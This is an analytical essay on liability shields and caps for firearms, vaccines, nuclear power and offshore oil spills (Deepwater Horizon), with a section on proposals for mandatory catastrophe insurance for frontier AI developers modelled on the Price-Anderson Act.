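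Seventy-seven members of Congress asked the Supreme Court to take the New York case (*Brief for U.S. Senator Ted Cruz, U.S. Representative Russell Fry*, 2026). The justices declined on June 15, 2026, which sets no national precedent (Stemple, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law*, 2026). Survivors of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo are among those who have sued under the law (Everytown Law, *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James*). Four days before the refusal, members of both houses introduced bills to "clarify" the federal protections (S. 4775 and H.R. 9298; GovInfo, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*). Bills to repeal the act have appeared in every Congress since 2013, and none has passed.

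### Did the firearms shield work, and was it justified?

The act probably increased the supply of firearms. A 2024 study by Mark Gius, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that it increased handgun production and sales but barely affected rifles and shotguns. The act took effect nationwide at once, so there are no unaffected states to compare. Other factors also raised handgun sales in the same years, including a 2008 Supreme Court decision recognizing an individual right to keep a gun at home.

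The act's effect on safety is even harder to isolate. Gun deaths rose from about 31,000 in 2005 to about 49,000 in 2021 and have since fallen, but more than half are usually suicides, and the city suits had little to do with suicide. The act also created no new way to look for preventable harm. Federal agents license and inspect dealers and trace guns found at crime scenes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of household products such as toasters, but it has had no authority over firearms since Congress created it in 1972.

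The best argument for the shield is that a local jury should not set national policy on a constitutional right. A nuisance verdict in Chicago could change what a manufacturer sells in Texas, where voters may want something different. The industry adds that it never sought complete immunity. NSSF's *Dispelling the Myths* (2021), a trade-association fact sheet, points to the exceptions for defective guns, lawbreaking and negligent entrustment.

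A second argument, that a company should not pay for a crime committed by somebody else, is less convincing. It works against strict liability, under which a manufacturer might owe damages for every shooting, but not against negligence, because the claimant would still have to show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. Senator Dianne Feinstein made this objection in 2005, when she said that the law ordinarily holds people liable for their own negligence even when others are liable too. She also said that no other industry had such an immunity, although vaccine makers already had a liability shield, then 19 years old.

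### Why vaccine makers got a shield

In the early 1980s parents began suing over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), claimants filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

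Many of these suits may have been mistaken. Geneticists later found that a number of children thought to have brain damage from vaccines had Dravet syndrome, a genetic form of epilepsy. But a company facing a jury in 1984 could not have known that, and the vaccine sold for too little to cover the cost of insuring against the risk.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The act sends most claims to a federal program that pays without requiring proof of fault, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). A claim takes the following course.

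1. The injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer.
2. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides whether the vaccine caused the injury. If the injury appears on an official list, the Vaccine Injury Table, and began within the listed time, the law presumes that it did. Otherwise the petitioner must show a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.
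3. A trust fund pays successful petitioners. It gets its money from a tax of $0.75 on each dose, with combination vaccines taxed once for each disease.
4. The petitioner may accept the decision, which ends any claim against the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court. A petitioner who has waited 240 days without a decision may also leave and sue.

For a listed injury, the program is easier on the claimant than strict liability, because the claimant does not even have to prove causation. But the act makes claims against the manufacturer harder than they would be under strict liability. Someone who leaves the program can sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, but not over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings.

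The Supreme Court decided *Bruesewitz* on the meaning of "unavoidable." Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a DTP shot as a baby in 1992. Her parents lost in the federal program, then sued Wyeth, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. Justice Scalia, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, rejected the suit. He reasoned that a different vaccine design could avoid almost any side effect, so allowing design claims would make "unavoidable" meaningless. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to make sure that manufacturers improve their designs as science advances.

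### What the fund has paid

By August 1, 2026, the federal vaccine injury compensation program had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs it. Petitioners had received $5.02 billion. The program usually pays lawyers' fees and costs even when the petitioner loses, and these brought the total to $5.67 billion. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

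HRSA reports 11,050 compensated people and 5.65 billion doses for 2006 through 2024, which is almost two people per million doses, although the agency puts the rate at about one. The program spent about $3.7 billion over those years, or roughly 66 cents a dose. The tax therefore covers the program's cost, and few buyers would notice it. About three quarters of those compensated had named a flu vaccine. The average award has fallen from around $740,000 in 1993 to $138,000 in 2025 as adult claims have replaced children's.

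The main disappointment has been delay. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they now take two to three years on average. The act allows only eight special masters, although petitions rose from 803 in 2015 to about 1,300 in 2025. The payment for a death is still the $250,000 that Congress set in 1986, although consumer prices have roughly tripled since then.

Delay in the compensation program also gives lawyers a way around the limits on suing manufacturers. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its human papillomavirus vaccine, most of them after going through the program. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled that claimants who had filed their petitions too late could not sue Merck.

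### Supply and safety after 1986

Liability stopped driving manufacturers out of the market, and the program now covers 16 vaccines. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* credits the program with keeping supply steady. It probably did in the first years, given how close the DTP market had come to collapse, but the country ran short of several childhood vaccines in 2001 and 2002, when Wyeth stopped making its tetanus vaccines and other companies had production trouble. Limiting liability can remove one reason to leave a market, but it cannot make a low-priced product with few suppliers profitable.

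The safety record is better than one might expect from Justice Sotomayor's dissent, partly because the act also required doctors to report certain reactions. The government set up a national reporting system in 1990, which in 1999 picked up cases of bowel obstruction in babies who had received RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine about 14 months after approval, without waiting for a lawsuit.

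Pertussis vaccines are the harder case. Japan adopted a gentler, acellular version in 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. Lawsuits over vaccine design might have shortened that delay. They might also have pushed manufacturers toward the acellular vaccine before its main weakness emerged, which is that its protection wears off sooner than the old vaccine's. A jury looking at one injured child would have had difficulty giving that weakness its proper weight.

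The tax once gave manufacturers a small reason to prefer safer designs. Congress originally set it at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and $0.06 for the version without pertussis, in line with the injuries it expected from each. Since 1997, every manufacturer has paid the same rate per disease regardless of its product's safety record. This is simpler but removes the reward for reducing side effects.

### Changes made and proposed in 2025 and 2026

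Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, promised in July 2025 to overhaul the program. He accuses it of routinely dismissing deserving cases or dragging them out for years, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*. The complaint about delay is fair, but the one about dismissals fits poorly with the 80% of cases decided in 2025 in which petitioners won compensation.

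Kennedy has suggested adding autism to the Vaccine Injury Table, or broadening the definitions of two brain conditions so that autism cases qualify. Experts told KFF Health News that either step would lead to a very large number of claims. In 2011 and 2012 the program had already dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, mostly autism claims that had accumulated over a decade and that special masters had rejected in test cases. A secretary can change the Table by regulation, though the change can be challenged in court. Extending the three-year deadline for petitions, which Kennedy also wants, would require an act of Congress. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia, said in Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025) that making it easier to sue could again force companies out of the vaccine business.

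The government has also cut back the list of vaccines it recommends for every child. A department spokesman told Bloomberg Government that the vaccines moved to "shared decision-making" between doctors and parents remain in the program (*New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*). A district court put the new schedule on hold, according to the legislative news site Legis1. In October 2026 the department announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments will probably increase the number of reports, whether or not injuries increase.

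The program still does not cover COVID-19 vaccines. People who blame them for an injury must instead claim from a separate fund for emergency countermeasures. That fund had received almost 11,000 such claims by March 2026.

### Why the vaccine model is hard to copy

| | Vaccines (1986) | Firearms (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Suits barred | Design defects; most others until the program has had its turn | Most suits over another person's unlawful use |
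| Suits left | Faulty batches, inadequate warnings | Six exceptions, chiefly knowing violations of laws on gun sales |
| Compensation without a suit | Federal fund, paid for by a tax on each dose | None under the act |
| New safety monitoring | Mandatory reports of certain reactions | None |

Vaccine makers also have a stronger claim to protection from lawsuits than gun makers do. A vaccinated child protects classmates who cannot be vaccinated, an external benefit that strict liability does not take into account. The person who risks the side effect usually benefits from the vaccine too. Gun owners value their guns for hunting, sport and self-defense, but they already pay for those benefits in the price. Whether armed citizens also make their neighbors safer is disputed, and most victims of gun crime had no part in the sale of the gun.

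A fund like the vaccine program could be proposed for gunshot victims, and also for people harmed by AI if developers receive the shields that some lawmakers have proposed. For guns, such a fund would be expensive. Americans buy roughly 15 million guns a year, and gun homicides killed about 15,000 people in 2024. Paying $250,000 for each death would cost $3.75 billion, or $250 per gun sold, before counting anyone who was wounded. A charge of that size would noticeably reduce sales of cheaper handguns. Economists might welcome the drop in sales, but Congress passed the firearms act partly to keep lawsuits from causing one.

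## Nuclear power: strict liability with a cap

The vaccine act bars most suits and pays injured people from a tax. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must pay after a severe accident even if they were careful, but only up to a limit. Congress created the limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after the companies it hoped would build reactors said they would not do so without one.

### Why companies wanted a limit

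Nuclear power began as a government monopoly. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors under federal license, and several formed a group to build an experimental plant. Insurance soon became the main obstacle, because private insurers would cover only about $60 million, while a 1957 government study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) that executives told Congress such a disaster was extremely unlikely, but that they would have to withdraw unless a law limited their liability. Their companies were large utilities and equipment makers, which would have been risking profitable older businesses for a new one with uncertain profits. A judgment-proof company, with few assets to lose, might have taken the risk.

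The act required operators to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government would pay the next $500 million, and the act capped liability at the combined total of $560 million.

### Who pays, and how much

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from reactor owners. For large reactors, the industry now covers everything up to the cap. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations listed the same limits for each site and reactor in August 2026.

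| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% of the premiums, about $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

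The site insurance costs about $1.1 million a year for a plant with one reactor, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Owners pay retrospective premiums only if an accident does more than $500 million of damage. After a $10 billion accident, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million and the owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor.

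The rules also reduce the risk that an owner will be unable to pay. Each owner must show every year that it could meet its share, for example with a letter of credit. If it defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and eventually end its license. But collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, because no owner pays more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

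If losses exceed the cap, Congress must decide whether to pay more, and the act names no source for the money. Taxpayers might cover the remaining losses, or victims might bear them. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The agency calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion.

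Small reactors have much less cover. An owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and pays no retrospective premiums. The government pays any further damages, up to a total liability of $560 million. This is the same figure as in 1957, when it was worth more than $6 billion in today's money. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, like the one the company NuScale has designed, could operate under a single $74 million policy.

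Even so, the American cap for large reactors is high by international standards. The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million jointly from the member states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

### Liability without proof of fault

Congress worried that state courts would disagree about whether victims had to prove negligence. In 1966 it required operators to waive their main legal defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release of radiation. An operator then cannot argue that it took reasonable care or that a saboteur or earthquake was to blame. Congress chose this approach over a federal strict-liability statute because a waiver interfered less with state law.

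The result is close to strict liability, and in one respect tougher, since ordinary strict liability often excuses harm caused by natural disasters or outsiders. Claimants must still prove that the radiation caused their injury, which is difficult for a cancer that appears 20 years later. The waiver also applies only if the NRC classifies the accident as severe enough. The NRC decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was not severe enough, although part of the reactor core had melted.

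The act also channels liability, which means that one party bears the cost of claims. A victim can still sue the company that made a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance pays. Suppliers therefore don't each have to buy insurance for the same disaster, and victims don't have to work out which of dozens of contractors was at fault. But channeling also weakens a supplier's financial reason to make a better valve, so operators and regulators have to check the supplier's work.

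### The Supreme Court's reasons for allowing the cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas challenged the act. A district judge ruled it unconstitutional. He found that the cap had no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost. He also thought it unfair that people near a plant should bear the cost of something that benefited everyone.

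The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978 without dissent. Chief Justice Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless Congress has acted irrationally. He wrote that any figure would have been somewhat arbitrary, and that Congress had chosen $560 million as a "starting point" that it could add to after a disaster.

Burger also thought victims gained something from the act. Under unlimited liability, the first people to win in court could exhaust a utility's assets and leave nothing for those who fell ill later. The act instead guaranteed a fund and limited payments to 15% of the money until a court had approved a plan that provided for later illnesses.

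Burger responded to the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness. He answered that it did not change the licensing process, that the utility itself might suffer the largest losses in an accident, and that the risk of bankruptcy was "no small incentive" to be careful. That risk is a good reason to expect utilities to try to prevent accidents, but a weaker reason to expect them to limit the damage from one. A utility that any large accident would bankrupt has little financial reason to build farther from a city.

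### Three Mile Island and the latest extension

Three Mile Island led to more claims than any other accident under the act. Insurers had $140 million available and almost at once began advancing living expenses to families who had evacuated. They asked families to return what they did not spend, and some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, according to the NRC, or roughly half of the insurance available.

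The system has paid modest claims quickly, but no American accident has yet required retrospective premiums, so it has not been tested by a disaster that cost billions. In March 2024 Congress extended the act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors that already have its protection keep it for as long as they operate.

### Licenses, inspections and fines

Burger's answer on carelessness depends on the regulator. A company needs the NRC's approval to build a reactor and to run it, and the agency inspects plants and can order them to shut down. It can also impose civil penalties of up to $372,240 per violation per day, a maximum it left unchanged this year (NRC, 2026). The NRC took 71 enforcement actions in its more serious category in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, though not all such actions include a fine.

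A shutdown usually costs more than a fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down, more than twice the maximum daily penalty for one violation.

The government relies more on penalties where it has removed liability altogether. The Department of Energy pays for any accident that its contractors cause at its own nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion. In return, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal charges for breaking those rules knowingly and willfully.

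In March 2026 the NRC issued separate licensing rules for advanced reactors, its first licensing rewrite in three decades (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). It has also approved inspection changes that reflect a cut of about 38% in resources for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections, according to Morgan Lewis. Plants may stay just as safe, but the case for the cap is weaker if inspectors visit less often.

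### What the cap is worth, and whether it weakens care

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators would otherwise have to insure against larger losses. Environment America concedes in *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* that the subsidy's value is difficult to estimate, and economists' estimates have varied widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000.

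Most of the disagreement is about how often a catastrophe will happen. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage and the industry pays $16.3 billion, which leaves $83.7 billion uncovered. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year, the subsidy is worth $837,000 per reactor a year, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.37 million. There have been too few large accidents for anyone to choose confidently between those odds.

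The effect on safety depends at least as much on how owners share the cost below the cap. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the public $10 million a year in expected harm. The owner of a single reactor saves only $100,000 in expected retrospective premiums, because it would pay the same $100 million as every other owner wherever the accident happened. Its main financial reason to buy the precaution is to protect the value of its own reactor.

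*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) defends a high cap. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets, with mandatory insurance up to the cap, makes more money available than unlimited liability would. Trout adds that beyond some point, perhaps $200 billion for AI, a higher cap would only make companies do less of the activity, without leading to more safety work. No evidence yet supports that figure, and doing less of the activity is sometimes the right result.

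### How operators came to police one another

Because plant owners share the cost of accidents, they have little reason to spend money on making their own plants safer, but a strong reason to worry about everyone else's. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation and brought tighter regulation for all of it, and owners realized that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Joseph Rees used as the title of a 1996 book. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing details about both companies began to come out, other owners pressed them to settle.

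The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, and that INPO's inspections affect the price. INPO works mostly through peer pressure, but when one company ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

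Trout argues that mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure, reduce risk better than insurers owned by outside investors, because members pay for each other's accidents, know the technology and can shame a careless colleague. American Nuclear Insurers, formed by investor-owned companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. But it insured Three Mile Island when the accident happened, and Trout admits that skeptics "have a point".

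The nuclear insurers seem to have judged risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The premiums would also have included a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the insurers may have been less pessimistic than the 1981 study implied.

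It is harder to tell whether the mutual improved safety, because federal regulation also became stricter after 1979. Trout accepts that INPO works partly because the NRC can revoke a license. NEIL also mainly insures the owners' own property. A meltdown destroys a plant worth billions of dollars, so owner and insurer both want to prevent it. An AI system, by contrast, could do enormous harm to other people without damaging its developer's data centers.

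### Insurance for frontier AI developers

Trout (2024) proposes a version of the nuclear system for frontier AI developers. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also takes Price-Anderson as a model and proposes linking liability caps to developer certification.

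In 2025 Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, set out the conditions under which a requirement to insure would make developers safer:

- It should apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophic risks.
- Each policy should cover at least about $2 billion, with no exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms.
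- Developers should not be able to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Otherwise the largest could simply insure themselves.
- The insurer should have a high rating for financial strength, so that developers cannot push it into charging too little.

Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool of outside insurers if they don't. A rule that made many companies buy $100 million policies for all kinds of AI accidents would do little good, because insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small risks and work out the causes of losses only after they happened.

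Trout also prefers strict liability to negligence when one insurer covers a whole industry. Courts often judge negligence by what other companies do, so the insurer could keep claims low by keeping the industry's safety practices lax. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm regardless of the industry's practices.

Insurance for AI developers is hard to price. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to developers that lack specific protections and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Charging by scale could discourage developers from deploying their models too widely, but it would not reward them for being more careful.

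*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points to another problem, which is agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but it would be harder to decide whether a power failure was an AI incident if the attackers who caused it had used a model for part of the work.

Insurers can also pay only a limited amount. Trout doubts that any company has more than $20 billion of cover in total. A $2 billion policy would cover 1% of the losses from the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. A policy of that size could still improve safety through inspections and conditions, but would leave most of the victims' losses uncovered.

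At the start of 2026, Armilla, Testudo, Munich Re, Chubb and others sold much more limited insurance, for small and medium-sized failures of AI products. Older business policies probably covered many such losses too, because they did not mention AI. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Nearly all policies already excluded war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so catastrophes were largely uninsured.

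Insurers told Trout that they might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. Trout expects that no insurer would offer much more than $500 million of cover unless the government intervened. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The owner of a single-reactor nuclear plant pays about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover.

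## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill: fines scaled to harm and fault

American law limits what an oil company owes in damages after an offshore spill, much as it limits what reactor owners owe after a nuclear accident. But the oil company loses that limit if it caused the spill through gross negligence or by violating a safety rule. It also faces a civil penalty for every barrel spilled.

These rules had their largest test in 2010. On April 20, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and set fire to the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico until engineers capped the well on July 15. BP ran the operation and owned 65% of the well, and Anadarko and MOEX owned the rest. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

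### The cap on damages

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for a spill is strictly liable for removing the oil and for certain kinds of damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*. In 2010 the owners of an offshore well had to pay the whole cost of removal, but no more than $75 million in damages. The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* lists the conditions that lift this cap:

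- gross negligence or willful misconduct by the company, its employees or its contractors caused the spill;
- a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule by any of them caused it;
- the company failed to report the spill, refused to help with the clean-up, or disobeyed a government order about it without good cause.

The nuclear cap has no such exceptions. The second exception makes the oil cap weak protection for a company after a major blowout, because investigators will often find that somebody broke a rule. That exception also gives companies a reason to follow the rules. Under strict liability without a cap, a company that causes $5 billion of damage owes $5 billion whether or not it complied. With a conditional cap, compliance could save it nearly all of that.

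The act required the president to raise the cap for inflation at least every three years, but the cap was still $75 million in 2010, after inflation had cut its value by about two fifths. In 2023 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases offshore tracts to oil companies, raised it from $137.66 million to $167.8 million, roughly restoring the original sum's purchasing power (BOEM). BOEM (2023) said the adjustments preserve deterrence and keep the risk from shifting to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a federal fund that can pay when the responsible company does not.

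BP waived the cap in October 2010, while denying that it had been grossly negligent. It had already agreed, under pressure from the White House, to set aside $20 billion for claims. BP probably gave up little by waiving the cap, since a single safety violation that helped cause the blowout would have lifted it anyway. The victims were lucky that BP was rich, because the act requires an offshore operator to prove only that it could pay an amount between $35 million and $150 million. A small company could have caused the same spill and gone bankrupt.

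### How the penalty works

The Clean Water Act adds a civil penalty, which a court calculates in four steps.

1. It decides who is liable. Anyone who owns, operates or is in charge of a well that releases a harmful amount of oil owes a penalty, even without being at fault. A visible film on the water is enough.
2. It determines how many barrels reached the water.
3. It multiplies that number by a maximum rate. The statute, as GovInfo reproduces it, sets $1,000 a barrel, or $3,000 if gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the spill. The government adjusts both rates for inflation.
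4. It weighs eight factors to choose a sum no higher than the maximum.

The second step required a three-week trial in 2013, which also covered BP's efforts to stop the leak. No meter had measured the flow. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), Judge Carl Barbier called the evidence dense, highly technical and conflicting. The government estimated that 5.0 million barrels had left the reservoir, and BP estimated 3.26 million. Both sides agreed to subtract the 810,000 barrels that ships had collected before the oil touched the sea.

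Much of the dispute was about how compressible the reservoir rock was, because more compressible rock pushes out more oil as the pressure falls. BP's expert relied on laboratory tests of what the government said were only three samples. The government used a compressibility figure almost twice as high, which BP itself had described during the emergency as the most likely. Barbier settled on 4.0 million barrels, of which 3.19 million went into the Gulf. The difference between the two sides' estimates was worth about $7.5 billion at the higher penalty rate.

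The table applies the maximum rates to the judge's figure. The rates come from the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*.

| | Without gross negligence | With gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per barrel in 2010 | $1,100 | $4,300 |
| Maximum for 3.19 million barrels | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Maximum per barrel in July 2026 | $2,364 | $7,093 |
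| Maximum for the same spill at 2026 rates | $7.5 billion | $22.6 billion |

The higher rate was almost four times the lower one in 2010 only because of how the government rounded earlier inflation adjustments. It is now three times the lower rate again, as Congress intended.

For a spill this large, charging by the barrel allows a far larger fine than charging by the day, which the statute also permits. In 2010 the daily penalty could reach $37,500 without gross negligence, or about $3.3 million over the 87 days of the spill. That is in the same range as the cap in California's frontier AI law, which is $1 million per violation.

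### The eight factors in practice

BP, MOEX and Transocean settled, so Anadarko was the only company whose penalty the judge had to set. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Penalty Phase* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015) addresses the penalty factors one at a time.

| Factor | What the judge found about Anadarko | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the violation | Largest oil spill in American waters | Toward the maximum |
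| Economic benefit from the violation | About $3.4 million, its share of the costs avoided | None |
| Culpability | Not at fault, since BP alone controlled the work | Strongly toward the minimum |
| Other penalties for the same spill | None paid | None |
| Prior violations | At least ten, most of them very minor | Slightly upward |
| Efforts to reduce the harm | $4 billion paid to BP for claims, but late and indirectly | Slightly downward |
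| Economic impact on the violator | Could afford even the maximum | None |
| Other matters as justice may require | No argument that justified a change | None |

Barbier started from Anadarko's maximum fine of $3.5 billion and reduced it to $50 a barrel, or $159.5 million. He reasoned that the penalty exists mainly to punish and deter, and that there was little reason to do either to a company that had done nothing wrong. A large fine might only discourage passive investors from funding offshore wells. But Anadarko had been part of the business that caused the spill, and a moderate fine might lead investors to choose more careful operators.

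This test gives almost no weight to the value of an activity. Anadarko asked for credit under the eighth factor for its contribution to the Gulf states' economies. Barbier refused, although an earlier court had given the refiner Citgo credit for being a major employer, and he added that the argument would not have changed the result. This makes sense for a penalty, because a company's customers and workers already reward it for what it produces, and a discount for useful companies would weaken the incentive to be careful at the companies that the most people depend on.

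The Citgo case also shows why courts need to estimate how much a violator saved. Citgo had put off maintenance that would have prevented a spill of about 54,000 barrels. The trial judge fined it $6 million after estimating that it had saved between $719 and $83 million. At the top of that range, Citgo would have saved far more than it was fined. The appeals court sent the case back for a better estimate, and the penalty rose to $81 million, according to the law firm MGKF.

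### The finding of gross negligence

BP's position was much worse than Anadarko's, largely because of a pressure test on the night of the explosion. Heavy drilling mud was holding back the oil, and the crew planned to replace it with lighter seawater before leaving the well. The test was supposed to show whether the cement would hold without the mud. Its readings were inconsistent, which meant it had failed, but BP's supervisor on the rig accepted it as a success.

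The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) found that a senior BP engineer in Houston then told the supervisor by telephone that the test could not count as a success with those readings. The call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that can close a well. The crew paused at 9:08 for an unrelated check, and at 9:14 the supervisor told them to continue. The engineer could have looked at the well's data on his own computer and called back, but he did not.

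BP argued that gross negligence meant recklessness, while the government said an extreme departure from reasonable care was enough. Barbier agreed with the government but also found BP reckless, so BP would have lost under either definition. His reasoning resembles the Hand formula because it compares the very small cost of repeating the test with the deaths and damage a blowout could cause. He cited a comment in the third Restatement that conduct becomes worse than ordinary negligence when the risk exceeds the cost of the precaution by a large enough margin.

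As a second, independent ground, he found that BP had made a series of negligent decisions that together amounted to gross negligence. He called three of them profit-driven. One was to skip a cement test, which saved about $1.5 million. Another was to use leftover material to separate the mud from the seawater, which avoided about $10 million in costs.

BP's last defense was that a company should not pay the higher penalty for its employees' misconduct unless management had approved it. The judge rejected this because Congress had removed a similar requirement in 1990. The ruling matters for any company in which fairly junior staff make safety decisions, since under BP's rule senior managers could protect the company by knowing less about those decisions.

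The judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, and found the two contractors merely negligent. He had not yet decided how much oil had spilled, so BP faced a penalty of up to $18 billion (JD Supra).

### What BP paid

BP agreed in 2015 to a civil penalty of $5.5 billion, about $1,700 a barrel. That was 40% of the maximum, but $2 billion more than the government could have collected without proving gross negligence. Barbier later wrote that BP's work to limit the damage would have inclined him to reduce its penalty significantly. WGBH (2015) reported that the government accepted less than it might have won in court so that money would reach the Gulf sooner. But BP was to pay over about 16 years, according to ECO Magazine, and the delay made the settlement cheaper for the company than the headline figure.

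The penalty was only about a quarter of a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments, according to the Department of Justice, Fortune (2015) and WorkBoat.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion |
| Damage to natural resources discovered later | Up to $0.7 billion |
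| Payments to the five Gulf states | $4.9 billion |
| Payments to local governments | Up to $1 billion |
| Other claims | $0.6 billion |

A special law sends 80% of the penalty to restoration work in the Gulf (Department of Justice), and the rest goes to the Trust Fund. The penalty therefore pays for some of the same work as the damages, though the two have different legal purposes.

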